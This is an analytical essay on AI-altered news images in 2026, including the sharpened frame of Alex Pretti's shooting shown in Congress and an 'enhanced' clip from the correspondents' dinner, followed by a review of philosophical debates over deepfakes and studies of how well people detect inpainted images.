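Corrections came quickly but did not reach everyone. Briceño's fact-check appeared on January 27, and Senator Dick Durbin of Illinois showed the picture on the Senate floor the next day, according to The Blaze's *'Photo tells the story': Democrat senator uses fake image of Pretti shooting* (2026). He called it a photo of the scene and said he was afraid it was "necessary to appreciate the horror of that moment", according to Grabien's *Dem Sen. Durbin Used a Fake, AI Generated Image*. The transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin Responds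 To The Killing Of Alex Pretti On The Senate Floor* shows that in the same speech he accused the Trump administration of telling Americans "don't believe your eyes".

Durbin posted a video of the speech on X on January 29, and several users demanded an apology. X attached a community note, a correction that users write and rate. On January 30 his spokesperson told AFP that staff had used a widely circulated photo without realising that someone had "slightly edited" it, and that they regretted the mistake (Channels TV, *'Misrepresent Reality': AI-Altered Shooting Image Surfaces In US Senate*, 2026). "Slightly" understates the edit, which left a head missing from the picture. But Durbin's main charge, that agents had killed Pretti and officials had misdescribed the killing, didn't depend on the altered frame, and he could have shown the genuine video instead.

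The picture appeared in Congress again eleven days after that statement, at a House Homeland Security Committee hearing on February 10. Someone who appeared to be a staff member held it up while Representative Bennie Thompson criticised the DHS secretary, Kristi Noem, according to The Federalist's *Top Dem Uses Fabricated AI Photo Of ICE* (2026). By then a correction had been available for two weeks, and another Democratic office had publicly admitted the same error. The conservative outlets The Federalist and The Blaze both cited the missing head in criticising the Democrats who had displayed the picture. WCBM's headline was more cautious: *Democrat appears to use AI-generated photo of Alex Pretti's death during hearing*.

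### Other altered footage from Minneapolis

A second video from the Pretti shooting was altered and described as "enhanced". The original shows an agent running off with Pretti's pistol. Some people argued that the gun had gone off by accident in the agent's hand and startled the other agents into firing. On January 28 a Facebook page under the name Karim Jovian posted a version that added a muzzle flash, smoke, and sparks where a bullet hits the pavement.

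*Video Of Alex Pretti's Gun Misfiring In ICE Agent's Hand* (Duke, 2026) examines a clip whose caption called it "AI enhanced" and said that AI "enhances the visuals of the bullet" to make it visible. This description is accurate only if there was a bullet to enhance. Duke compared the two versions of the clip and concluded that the altered one should be labelled "AI-generated", because the tool had added events and changed the scene. He left open whether the gun had really misfired, and the altered clip can't help to settle that. He gave no figure for its reach.

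A similar case had occurred in Minneapolis earlier in the month. On January 7 an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good, a 37-year-old woman, in her car. The agent's face is covered in the source footage, a bystander's video that the Minnesota Reformer published. Within hours, X users were asking Grok to "unmask" him. AFP found dozens of posts with such images. NPR (2026) later published the invented face beside the original to show how people were altering real evidence.

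The invented face did more harm than an image of a headless agent could, because people tried to identify the person it showed. According to The Minnesota Star Tribune, it led to misinformation targeting the wrong person. The newspaper later identified the agent, whose face did not match the generated one. PolitiFact traced the images to frames of the bystander's video and told readers they were not real photos.

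News organisations were more careful with footage of the killing of Pretti than with pictures of him. The Star Tribune reported that no credible outlet had published the enhanced frame. But the cable channel MS NOW aired an altered version of his staff portrait that broadened his shoulders, and told Snopes that it had taken the picture from the internet without knowing it had been edited. PetaPixel's *This AI-Enhanced Photo of Alex Pretti Was Aired by Major News Outlets* (2026) reports that critics accused the channel of trying to make him look more handsome.

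### Enhanced pictures from a war and two shootings

The sharpened picture that showed a US pilot in Kuwait with four fingers came from the war that began with US and Israeli attacks on Iran in February 2026. On March 2, Kuwait was reported to have mistakenly shot down three US warplanes, and the video of the pilot began to circulate that day. The sharpened picture spread widely, and some news outlets published it. AFP's fact-checkers found the blurry version on Telegram, and satellite imagery confirmed where the video was filmed (Dawn carried their report in mid-March).

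The enhanced picture correctly showed that Kuwaitis had found a downed American pilot. It would have misled a reader who wanted to identify the pilot, because its facial detail was not in the original. The picture that exaggerated a fire near Erbil airport, which users shared after Iranian strikes on March 1, was worse evidence even for the basic story, because viewers would judge the strike's damage by the size of the fire.

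During the White House Correspondents' Association dinner on April 25, a man ran through a security checkpoint at the Washington Hilton, one floor above the ballroom where the guests were. President Trump posted footage of the incident that had been recorded from security monitors, which partly explains its poor quality. An X user who goes by Seth Weathers then enhanced it. *This isn't 'unedited raw security footage'* (Briceño, 2026) lists errors in the enhanced clip, including a white box that covers the running man's body until he passes the checkpoint and a black blob that looks sometimes like furniture and sometimes like an agent in a tuxedo. Two agents also kneel facing each other while the suspect runs the other way.

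Although Weathers warned about invented detail, he thought his version gave "a better view of what took place". The Facebook user who captioned it as unedited left a watermark from the video-editing app CapCut in the top left corner. Malashenko (2026) used that watermark and Weathers's own statement to refute the caption in *Viral Clip Is NOT Real Raw Security Footage*, and was capturing evidence by April 27. Fact-checkers at the Spanish broadcaster RTVE found the same faults frame by frame, according to EBU Spotlight's *5 viral myths as dinner shooting sparks fresh conspiracy theories*. The only firm figure for the video's reach is the two million views of Benny Johnson's copy. He mentioned the AI later in a separate post, which many of those viewers may not have seen.

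After a gunman killed three people at an In-N-Out restaurant in Idaho on August 1, an X account posted a picture that appeared to show the suspect, Chad Williams, holding a rifle. The account described the picture as "enhanced", and the post drew more than 1.4 million views. The New York Post ran the picture on August 1 and 2 and credited the account. In *Alleged images of In-N-Out gunman Chad Williams have signs of AI manipulation*, Tuquero (2026) listed the faults that two computer scientists saw in it: a wavy wall, forearms that joined the weapon at impossible angles, and a bush that seemed detached from the scene.

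The correction was weaker than in the other cases because nobody had established where the picture came from. Tuquero found a lower-quality version on Facebook and Reddit that seemed to be the original, but the police could not immediately confirm that the image was authentic. The published video that Tuquero found showed the gunman only from a distance. On August 3 ABC News published a photograph of Williams from a college he had attended, and his features did not match the face in the viral picture. This is good evidence that the face was wrong, but it does not establish whether the rest of the picture came from real footage, so this may not be an altered frame in the strict sense.

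### A clear view of an accident that the camera barely recorded

On June 18, 2024, a woman in Pontianak, Indonesia, stepped back from a treadmill and fell to her death from a window. The gym's security camera recorded the accident, but the view was blurry and partly blocked. In November 2026, a video appeared online with a clear, close view of a woman falling in the same way. A model had generated the whole scene using the real recording as a guide, so the case is near the border between altering footage and replacing it.

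The earliest dated copy described in Lead Stories' *FAKE 2026 Video Based On 2024 Indonesian Incident* (2026) was posted on X on November 15, in a wide format that includes a yellow railing and the floor below. The next day, a TikTok account posted a five-second mirror-image version inside a narrated report of 1 minute and 17 seconds. The narrator, who had a British accent, called the victim Sienna, never mentioned Indonesia, and blamed a malfunctioning treadmill and a window that she had opened without permission. According to the caption, the gym's penalty was £500,000.

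According to court records, however, the victim's family received a settlement of 225 million rupiah (about £9,400), and the gym's owner received a suspended one-year sentence. The TikTok caption exaggerated the payment more than fiftyfold. The narration also gave the dead woman a false name and partly blamed her for the accident. The invented video made this story more convincing because it appeared to show the events.

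Lead Stories published its correction on November 19, four days after the X post, but gave no view count. Three detection tools, Hive Moderation, Sightengine and Google's SynthID checker, had found no sign of AI in the video. The fact-checker exposed it by finding the 2024 recording and comparing the two, which was possible only because the gym had released its footage.

### An altered picture from the White House

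In January 2026, Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer and activist, was arrested after a protest that disrupted a church service in Minnesota. On January 22, Kristi Noem's account posted a photograph of the arrest. Minutes later, the White House's official X account posted an altered version in which Levy Armstrong was crying, although video of the arrest showed no tears.

The change was easy to prove because the original, a clear photograph, was already public on a cabinet member's account. It was also harder to excuse as an accident, since sharpening a clear picture doesn't require guessing at missing detail and would not be expected to add tears.

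Durbin's office called its use of the Pretti picture a mistake, but the White House defended its post, and its deputy communications director, Kaelan Dorr, wrote that "the memes will continue". David Rand, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, said in *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (Huamani, 2026) that calling the White House picture a meme looked like an attempt to pass it off as a joke. He found its purpose "much more ambiguous" than that of the cartoonish images the administration had posted before. X eventually showed a disclaimer that the photo had been digitally altered to make the woman in it "appear to be in distress".

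### What the cases have in common

In nearly all the cases that involved AI, the original recording was poor and the public badly wanted to see more than it showed. An enhanced version appeared within hours or days. The timing of the gym video is an exception, since no news event explains it.

Disclosure gave limited protection. The people who posted the misfire clip, the dinner video and the Idaho picture all described them as enhanced. "Enhanced" sounds like an improvement, and a reader who doesn't know how the tools work may trust the picture more because of the word. Only Weathers said outright that the AI had made things up, and his warning did not stay attached to the video as it spread.

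The corrections mostly appeared within a week and relied on finding the source footage, which works better for events that many people filmed. In Minneapolis, fact-checkers had several videos from different angles, so they could establish that Pretti held a phone, whatever the enhanced frame seemed to show. An altered frame from the only recording of an event would be much harder to refute, especially if the person who altered it never released the original.

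Fact-checkers' cases overstate how far a typical altered frame spreads. Lead Stories, for example, says it looks for false or misleading material that is "going viral", so it is unlikely to notice an altered frame that forty people saw in a group chat. The view and share counts in these cases also include people who recognised the fake, and some who shared it to criticise it.

The selection probably also makes the fakes look cruder than they are. Suppose half of all widely shared altered frames contain a glaring error, such as a missing head, and the other half contain one neat change. If fact-checkers caught 60% of the first kind and 5% of the second, about 92% of the published cases would contain a glaring error. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, because an altered frame that everyone accepts as genuine never appears in a fact-check.

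## Three views of the danger

Fact-checks cannot show how much harm altered frames do, so much of the debate has been about what harm to expect, given how people use recordings. Some writers fear most that people will believe false pictures. Others think the alarm is out of proportion, and a third group worries most that people will stop believing genuine pictures. Nearly all of them wrote about deepfakes in the older sense of software that puts one person's face or voice onto a recording of another. Most of their reasoning applies to any recording, so it also applies to altered frames, though the difference between the two kinds of fake matters in a few places.

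### False pictures as evidence

Don Fallis, a philosopher at Northeastern University, argued in Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) that videos will carry less information once they are easy to fake. People trust video partly because it has been hard to fake, at least compared with a sketch or a spoken claim. Genuine videos would also carry less information, even if nobody ever fell for a fake.

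"Information" has an exact meaning here, which Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, set out before disputing Fallis's conclusion. Let *S* be an event and *R* a recording that appears to show it. The recording carries the information that the event happened if *R* is more likely to exist when *S* is true than when it is false. The amount of information depends on the ratio of the two probabilities:

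P(*R* | *S*) / P(*R* | not-*S*)

Atencia-Linares and Artiga compare this to the bright stripes of the coral snake, which warn predators that it is venomous. If harmless milk snakes with similar stripes become common, the stripes will be a less reliable warning, although the coral snake has not changed. Similarly, a camera's unaltered pictures can become weaker evidence even though the camera works exactly as before.

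Bayes' rule shows how much weaker the evidence becomes. After someone sees the recording, the odds that the event happened equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio above. Suppose a rumour spreads that a police officer struck a protester, and a viewer thinks the odds are 1 to 10, or about 9%. If the officer did it, there is a 90% chance that a frame showing the blow will turn up. If not, there is a 0.1% chance that a convincing frame will turn up anyway. The ratio is 900, so seeing such a frame should move the viewer to odds of 90 to 1, or about 99%.

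If easy editing raises the chance of a convincing false frame from 0.1% to 5%, the ratio falls to 18 and the odds to 1.8 to 1, a probability of 64%. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for any class of news picture. But they show that even a viewer who makes no mistakes can go from near certainty to not much better than a coin toss.

The size of the loss depends on how likely the event seemed to begin with.

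| Odds before seeing the frame | Probability after, with a ratio of 900 | Probability after, with a ratio of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 99.9% | 94.7% |
| 1 to 10 | 98.9% | 64.3% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 47.4% | 1.8% |

The change matters a great deal for surprising events, which are the ones people most want to see footage of, but hardly at all for events they half expected.

Ordinary deception is a further harm. A viewer who has not noticed how easy editing has become will keep using a ratio of 900 when the true one is 18, and will be 99% sure of something that deserves 64%. With altered frames, this mistake can be confined to one detail. If a phone and a pistol would leave the same blur, the ratio for a pistol that appears after sharpening is 1, so seeing it should not change anyone's mind. But the street, the coats and the kneeling agents in the same picture may all be accurate, and a viewer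 will tend to trust the pistol because of them.

Small edits may also get past the usual checks. Investigators often verify a picture by working out where and when it was taken, and an altered frame can pass because its source footage comes from that place and time. Satellite imagery confirmed where the video of the American pilot in Kuwait was filmed, but it could not show whether the sharpened version gave the pilot the right number of fingers. A correct finding about the location can make an invented detail look more trustworthy.

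In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020), the philosopher Regina Rini argues that a false recording is worse than a false statement. Most of what anyone knows about public events comes from other people's testimony. Rini says it is reasonable to accept that testimony partly because people who keep getting things wrong acquire a reputation as liars or idiots. Recordings add an independent check, which Rini calls an "epistemic backstop". In 1974 Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known of the Watergate cover-up, and his aides vouched for him, until he had to release a tape on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry. He resigned within weeks. In 2018 a senior Japanese finance official, Junichi Fukuda, denied sexually harassing a reporter, but she had recorded him on her phone, and he too resigned.

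A recording can also settle disagreements between honest witnesses. When John F. Kennedy was shot in 1963, people in the crowd were sure they had heard shots from different places, and Abraham Zapruder's film gave investigators a common reference. Rini adds that the film may also have misled them. On one theory, the first shot came before Zapruder started filming, so investigators tried to fit three shots into a film that covered two. If such a recording is false, it can also discredit accurate witnesses, because people use it to decide whom to disbelieve.

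Rini uses a painting to explain the special standing of recordings. Leo von Klenze's picture of a ruined temple at Agrigento, in Sicily, looked wrong to Rini, who had been there but couldn't say why. A photograph showed that Klenze had painted the temple from an angle that doesn't exist. Following the philosopher Dan Cavedon-Taylor, Rini holds that a painting is like testimony, because its reliability depends on its maker's skill and honesty, while looking at a photograph is closer to seeing the thing itself. An AI-enhanced frame is like a photograph in some places and a painting in others. Viewers can't tell which parts are which, so they rely on what the AI added without knowing it.

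Rini offers four replies to the objection that trust in pictures has survived decades of Photoshop. Two are that moving pictures grip people more than stills do, and that machine learning allows fakes in bulk, so a propagandist can flood a public argument with conflicting videos until people give up on judging any of them. The other two bear more directly on altered frames.

One view is that a doubtful photograph becomes much harder to check when the video behind it may also have been edited. In 2019, a photograph seemed to show Joe Biden sucking his wife's finger at a campaign rally. A journalist who suspected editing looked for the video, which showed something only slightly less strange. Fact-checkers similarly used bystanders' videos to refute the Pretti frame.

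The remaining reply concerns how quickly footage can be faked. In 2016 Donald Trump's campaign manager, Corey Lewandowski, was accused of grabbing a reporter's arm, and the campaign answered that no camera had caught it. Reporters then found two videos from different angles, which were persuasive because nobody could have faked matching footage overnight. In the example above, a second independent frame with a ratio of 18 would raise the odds from 1.8 to 1 to about 32 to 1, or 97%. But the second frame adds almost nothing if anyone who faked the first could have faked the second as easily. In 2020 Rini was thinking "perhaps five years or ten" ahead, and phone apps that edit video by typed request arrived six years later.

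### The case that the alarm is overstated

All of this assumes that more convincing fakes will reach people and change what they think. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) dispute this in *Misinformation reloaded?*, arguing that demand, not supply, limits how much misinformation people consume. False stories were already cheap to make, free to read and far more numerous than anyone could get through, yet the average internet user sees few of them. A small and very active group consumes most of them, typically strong partisans or people with little trust in institutions, who can already find what they want. Generative AI does not create new demand for falsehood or give people more time to read it, so a larger supply should mostly go unread.

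Simon and colleagues think better quality would not change much either. Forgers could already make convincing pictures with Photoshop, but many didn't bother, because a crude picture or a real one with a false caption was enough. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have also argued that the hard part of spreading misinformation is reaching people, not making the content. AI can improve honest journalism too. Because people see far more reliable content than misleading content, Simon and colleagues estimate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times as much as it increases the appeal of reliable content to tip the balance.

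Picture quality may also affect belief less than Fallis and Rini suppose. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, replies to both that the believability of visual misinformation depends on more than technical polish. The Pretti frame supports this point. People presumably overlooked its faults because they already knew that the killing had happened.

But altered frames fit the demand argument less well than invented stories do. Simon and colleagues accept that more supply would matter if people wanted something they could not get. After a shooting recorded on a shaky phone, very many people want a clear view that the footage doesn't give them, and they are not looking for falsehood. Anyone can now offer them a sharp version within the hour, which nobody could do until recently. The audience for such a picture also extends well beyond the committed partisans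 who read most false news, and has included a US senator's staff.

*Misinformation reloaded?* lists four common worries about generative AI but does not discuss at length the one behind many of these cases, that ordinary users will accidentally produce plausible falsehoods. Simon and colleagues saw no clear route by which such mistakes, "in the hands of well-intentioned users", could spread and become a significant risk to society. The sharpened clip from the correspondents' dinner spread by one such route, losing its maker's warning as others reposted it. Whether such mistakes pose a significant risk is still open. Simon and colleagues also acknowledge that their evidence comes mostly from rich democracies with competitive news media.

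Atencia-Linares and Artiga defend recordings on different grounds. They accept Fallis's claim that fakes reduce the information in pictures, but deny that this is a serious threat. In nature, signals stay reliable despite mimics when some combination of four conditions holds: sender and receiver want the same outcome, the signal is physically hard to fake, faking takes more effort than honesty, or other animals punish cheats. They find all four in photography. Landlords and prospective tenants both benefit from accurate pictures of a flat, cameras work largely automatically, editing takes extra skill and time, and newspapers discipline photographers who doctor their work. Fakers depend on this system too, because fakes work only while people generally believe pictures.

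Atencia-Linares and Artiga add that trust can be sensible even when fakes are common. A bee loses little by visiting a flower without pollen, so it does best to keep visiting flowers that look right. Let *b* be the benefit of believing a true picture and *c* the harm from believing a false one. Believing is worthwhile, on average, when the odds that the picture is true are greater than *c*/*b*. At odds of 1.8 to 1, a viewer should still believe a picture if the harm from a mistake would be less than 1.8 times the benefit of a correct belief. Their own example is funny cat videos, where mistakes do almost no harm. The Minneapolis case, in which people tried to identify an invented face, suggests that mistakes do far more harm when a picture accuses a named man of murder.

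The weak point in this argument is the effort needed to make a fake. In 2022, they could say that a convincing deepfake needed a graphics processor, editing skill and a good deal of footage of the person. They conceded that the system might fail if honest and dishonest pictures became equally easy to make. That has nearly happened for changes to an existing clip, which now take only a typed sentence. That leaves shared interest and punishment to discourage deception. Shared interest is strong between a landlord and a tenant but weaker after a political killing, when many of the people posting pictures want to win an argument.

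*Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (Habgood-Coote, 2023) argues that the reliability of recordings depends mainly on social norms, including punishment for breaking them. It rejects Rini's claim that photographs have given people something close to direct sight, and compares trusting a picture to trusting a thermometer. Nobody can hold a thermometer responsible for an error, but its readings are good only if the people who designed, made and maintained it did their jobs properly. Someone who believes a news photograph similarly relies on photographers, editors and publishers to follow rules and penalise those who break them. Some people have always broken those rules, so on this view more fakes make recordings less reliable without turning them into a different kind of evidence.

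Habgood-Coote describes earlier fakes that make the present look less new. In the 1860s William Mumler sold photographs that used multiple exposures to show the dead beside the living. After his trial in 1869, a New York newspaper asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" In 1871, after the fall of the Paris Commune, the portraitist Eugène Appert sold scenes of its atrocities labelled with dates. He photographed the real streets, posed actors separately, and replaced their heads with those of actual Communards, so his pictures were fairly similar to altered video frames. In 1898 film-makers used toy boats to stage naval battles of the Spanish-American War.

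News photographs became trustworthy even though darkroom techniques kept improving. In the 1880s American newspapers routinely retouched pictures by hand, and reporters added invented details to their stories. By the late 1890s reporters who wanted a reputation for factual reporting had turned "fake" into an insult, and news photographers later did the same. Habgood-Coote concludes that societies have managed faking by changing what people tolerate, and that the search for better detectors distracts from that work.

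Applying this to altered frames raises two difficulties. The cleanup was slow, since one New York tabloid was still printing composite scenes around 1930. It also worked through a profession whose members could lose their jobs and reputations, a risk that an anonymous user who sharpens a still doesn't face. Habgood-Coote's remarks about how bad most deepfakes look, which drew on clumsy 2022 videos of Volodymyr Zelensky and Vladimir Putin, are also out of date, but the argument about norms doesn't depend on them.

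It also suggests a correction to the arithmetic. A single ratio for all pictures is misleading, because the chance that a frame is false depends on who passes it on. If a news agency checks its pictures so well that only 0.1% of false rumours acquire a convincing frame on its service, its ratio stays at 900 whatever happens on social media. Easy editing then makes sources matter more, without making all pictures worthless. This helps only viewers who know where a picture came from and have a reliable source to turn to. Neither is certain when the picture arrives as a screenshot, and the New York Post's use of the "enhanced" Idaho picture shows that an established outlet can pass on a doubtful picture.

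People who hold this view have mostly become more confident of it. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, conclude that generative AI did not have the large effects others had predicted on the 2024 elections, and that older sources of influence overshadowed it. Gavin Wilde of the Carnegie Endowment, a US research institute, discussed the long history of fakery in *Rethinking Deepfake Response with Gavin Wilde* (Sherman, Wilde and Patja, 2025). He has also written of an "institutional backstop", a phrase that echoes Rini's. Courts also have long experience with fakes. They were dealing with double-exposed photographs in the 1860s, according to Starling Lab (2026), a Stanford group, which reports the view that existing rules of evidence already do a pretty good job of letting lawyers challenge forgeries.

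The election result is good evidence against the most dramatic forecasts. It is weaker evidence about altered frames, because an election result has many causes and one picture will rarely decide it. A false frame could change no votes and still mislead people about who drew a weapon. The tools ordinary people had in 2024 were also much worse at editing real video than those of 2026.

### Losing belief in genuine footage

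The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron gave the third fear its best-known name, the liar's dividend. In a 2019 article that Rini quotes, they wrote that as the public learns how convincing fakes can be, some people will try to escape accountability by calling genuine recordings fake. They can do this without making a fake or knowing how to, as long as other people have made some and the audience has heard about them.

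The liar also doesn't have to convince anyone that the recording is fake. Suppose a genuine frame comes from a careful source and should have a ratio of 900. If talk of AI leads viewers to treat the ratio as 18, those who began at odds of 1 to 10 will reach only 64% instead of 99%. Those who began at 1 to 1,000 will stay below 2% instead of reaching nearly 50%. That can be enough for an accused official, because the dispute is again one person's word against another's.

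Rini ranks this danger above deception. She asks readers to imagine that Nixon had said someone used voice software to make the tape. In 1974 hardly anyone would have believed him. Today a politician could say the same about a damaging recording, experts could spend weeks on television disagreeing over a blink or a lip movement, and the public would probably divide along party lines. Rini calls such an episode a "backstop crisis". Whoever was right, everyone who followed the argument has learned that a reasonable person can reject a recording, and will remember it when the next one appears.

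Something like this happened in Gabon after President Ali Bongo had a stroke in 2018 and disappeared from public view for months. When a video of him appeared late that year, some opponents said a machine had generated it, and a few thought he was dead. Bongo later reappeared, and the video was probably genuine, but Rini notes that the accusation contributed to a failed coup attempt. The stroke and the long absence would have caused rumours anyway, so it is hard to say how much the idea of deepfakes added.

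A slower effect is that people who know a camera may be running have a reason to speak carefully. Rini considers this more important than the occasional dramatic correction. After President Trump fired the FBI director James Comey in 2017, he warned that Comey had "better hope" there were no tapes of their conversations. No tapes appeared, but many observers counted the episode in Comey's favour, because a man who thinks he may have been recorded has good reason to tell the truth. If anyone can dismiss a recording, this reason weakens, and so does the case for trusting strangers' accounts of public events. Rini admits that these claims are speculative. They rest on the suspicion that people lie less about public events than they did before cameras were common, and nobody has measured whether they do.

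Rini argues that losing trust in recordings would do harm during the transition, even if people trusted them too much in the first place and a shock might do them good. Nobody alive has lived without recordings, and people who suddenly had to manage without them might become gullible or paranoid. The losses would also be unequal. Phone videos have let people whom the public tends to disbelieve prove what was done to them, as Black Americans have with police violence, whereas a police department has other ways of being believed.

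Simon and colleagues think the technology matters little here as well. Powerful people denied genuine recordings before generative AI, and Trump questioned the authenticity of the *Access Hollywood* tape, on which he had boasted about groping women. They think a denial succeeds mainly because of partisanship and existing trust in the person making it. That is a fair objection to treating every denial as a product of AI. But the third view can still hold if denials that once sounded desperate now sound plausible to people who are not partisans, and the objection doesn't rule that out.

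Altered frames make the problem worse because they give people a true claim to use when dismissing real footage. Anyone who wanted to dismiss the footage of Alex Pretti's death could correctly point out that the picture a senator displayed was AI-altered. A careless listener might then conclude that the other pictures were altered too. Wholly invented videos don't do this because, unlike enhanced frames, they have no genuine original to discredit. People who spread enhanced frames are often trying to draw attention to the footage that the frames undermine.

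### Where the views part

The three views are less opposed than their advocates sometimes suggest. Harris (2022) points out in *Real Fakes* that fakes can both promote false beliefs and suppress true ones. Rini fears both effects, as do Chesney and Citron. The review *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* cites Chesney and Citron's warnings about manipulated elections. In the example, believing a fake means using a ratio that is too high, and doubting a real picture means using one that is too low. The same person can make both errors, by believing a picture that suits them and doubting one that doesn't.

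The sceptics also partly agree with the third view. Simon and colleagues warn that exaggerated talk about AI can lower trust in accurate news. This is close to what Chesney and Citron fear, except that Simon and colleagues blame the people raising the alarm. They and Habgood-Coote both accept that something is wrong. Simon and colleagues want stronger news organisations. Habgood-Coote thinks "are deepfakes bad?" is the wrong question and that the worst harms will fall on minorities, through sexist and racist propaganda that works whether or not anyone believes it is real.

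In practice, the three views conflict over how to respond to a worried public. Encouraging suspicion causes more false alarms, which is worth accepting only if altered frames are common and deception, rather than doubt, is the main harm. Whether those conditions hold depends on five factual questions.

1. Can viewers tell? How much information a picture carries depends on the receiver, as Atencia-Linares and Artiga note. If people can pick out altered frames, they can discard them, and the rest lose little of their value. Fallis's argument has force only to the extent that they can't.
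2. Why do people trust and share these frames? If they mainly want support for what they already think, a better fake adds little to a false caption, as Simon and colleagues expect. If they are trying to see what happened, a sharper picture could mislead people whom ordinary propaganda doesn't reach.
3. Do altered frames change what people believe and remember? Someone can look at a picture, accept it and still hold the same opinion of the event. The first view requires a lasting effect, preferably one that survives a correction.
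4. Does doubt spread to genuine footage? Rini predicts that each exposed fake will damage recordings in general. Habgood-Coote's account allows people to lose faith in one source and keep it in others. Simon and colleagues would expect denials to work chiefly on the denier's own supporters.
5. Does marking help? A label on altered pictures, or a provenance record on genuine ones, could let viewers use the right ratio for each. It could also make them suspicious of everything that has no mark, including honest footage from an old phone.

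## Can viewers tell that a frame has been altered?

People who know that some pictures are fake, and who look carefully for signs of editing, catch about six in ten inpainted images and clips. They also wrongly reject about a quarter of the genuine ones. This is better than guessing, but too unreliable to keep altered frames from passing as evidence. Detection rates vary widely with the kind of edit, the scene and the tool, and people scrolling through a feed probably do worse.

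### Looking without noticing

Psychologists knew long before generative AI that people miss large changes in pictures. Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997), in *To See or Not to See*, alternated two versions of a colour photograph that differed in one object, which vanished, moved or changed colour. Each picture appeared for about a quarter of a second, followed by a blank grey field for 80 milliseconds, so the display flickered. Viewers knew that something would change and pressed a key when they saw what it was.

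Without the blank fields, viewers needed 0.9 seconds on average to find a change. With the blank fields, they took 4.7 seconds when the change was to something central to the scene and 10.9 seconds when it was to something marginal. In some pictures, finding the change took about 50 seconds. An object counted as central if at least three of five other people mentioned it when describing the photograph, and as marginal if none did. The marginal changes were on average larger, so size doesn't explain the difference. Showing each picture for longer hardly helped, but naming the changed object in advance made it much quicker to find.

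Rensink and colleagues concluded that people notice a change only when they are paying attention to the thing that changes. A sudden change normally produces a flash of movement that draws the eye, but the flicker in the experiment hid that flash. Someone who watches a genuine video in the morning and sees an altered still from it in the evening gets no flash either, and has to compare the still with a memory several hours old. Applying the laboratory result to this case is a long extrapolation. Part of the result is encouraging, because viewers found central changes more than twice as fast as other changes, and the object in a victim's hand is central to the scene.

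Most people who see an altered frame have never seen the source footage, so they have nothing to compare it with. Anyone who has both pictures can line them up and switch between them without a gap, which should make the edit obvious almost at once.

People can look straight at something odd without recognising it. Researchers at Harvard asked 24 experienced radiologists to find small nodules in lung scans, and added a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, to the last set. Twenty did not report the gorilla. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it.

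The radiologists were searching for nodules, not for a gorilla. Similarly, someone reading about a shooting is trying to learn what happened, not checking whether the pavement looks right. The Senate staff who chose the AI-enhanced picture of Alex Pretti's killing must have looked at it, and probably at the spot where an agent's head was missing.

### How often people catch inpainting

Brison and colleagues asked 80 people to judge 20 video clips each from their *FakeParts* collection as real or fake, and to explain every answer. (Their appendix gives the number of people as 60.) About half of the 1,600 judgements were of genuine clips. The rest were of several kinds of altered footage, face swaps and fully generated video.

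The last column of the table gives *d′*, the measure of viewers' ability to detect alterations. It is calculated from the published rates, using the same 24.2% false alarm rate throughout.

| Kind of clip | Called fake | *d′* |
|---|---|---|
| Inpainted (an object removed) | 58.8% | 0.92 |
| Face swap | 61.2% | 0.98 |
| Invented frames between two real ones | 67.6% | 1.16 |
| Outpainted | 80.0% | 1.54 |
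| Recoloured animal | 98.3% | 2.82 |
| Fully generated (three types) | 71.5–82.1% | 1.27–1.62 |
| Genuine | 24.2% | – |

Brison and colleagues found that viewers caught, on average, 70.0% of partial deepfakes and 76.6% of fully generated videos, a difference of 6.6 percentage points. Inpainting was the hardest kind of partial deepfake to spot, with a detection rate 17.8 points below the average for fully generated video. These results do not support the paper's claims that partial deepfakes reduce human accuracy by more than 30% (in the abstract) or more than 40% (in the introduction) compared with traditional deepfakes.

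However, the average difference is small partly because it includes the recoloured clips, in which a model changed the colour of an animal and almost everyone noticed. Without those clips, the average for partial deepfakes falls to about 65%. Removing an object is also closer than recolouring an animal to what someone altering news footage might do.

These rates are rough, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way if the judgements of fake clips were spread evenly over the eight kinds, at about 100 each. The clips also differed in ways unrelated to the edit. The genuine videos in the collection averaged 28 frames a second, while the inpainted ones ran at six. If participants saw the clips in that form, jerky movement alone could have revealed many of the fakes, and the true rate for a smooth inpainted clip would be lower.

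Movement was one of the main things participants mentioned, such as jitter and unnatural transitions, which a screenshot doesn't show. They also wrote about odd faces and bodies, blurred textures, mismatched shadows, and objects that behaved impossibly.

A larger study of still images produced a similar result. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, recruited 153 people in ten countries and showed each 20 pictures, with no time limit. Participants correctly identified 63.8% of the pictures with ordinary inpainting and 71.6% of the genuine ones. They did slightly better when the edited area was large (68.1%) than when it was small (61.2%). The overall *d′* is 0.92, the same as for inpainted video in the other study. Given the margins of error, the exact match is luck, but the similarity is some reassurance that neither result is due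 to chance.

Viewers' ability to detect altered frames gives only limited protection against the loss of information that Fallis describes. In the video study, people accepted 75.8% of genuine clips and 41.2% of inpainted ones as real. A viewer's judgment that a clip was real therefore raised the odds that it was genuine by a factor of only 1.8. In the still-image study, the factor was 2.0.

Suppose that 5% of the frames in a feed are inpainted. A viewer who performs as well as participants in the video study and discards every frame that looks fake will reduce that share to about 3%, but will also discard nearly a quarter of the genuine frames. Careful looking helps, but it comes nowhere near making recordings as reliable as they were when few people could alter them.

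### What makes an edit hard to spot

Viewers can miss an edit because they never look at it, or because they look at it and see nothing wrong. *Attention Capture Is Not Detection* (Deng, 2026) used eye tracking to distinguish these two cases. In an online experiment, 59 people viewed 60 photographs and judged whether AI had modified each one, while software used their webcams to estimate where they were looking.

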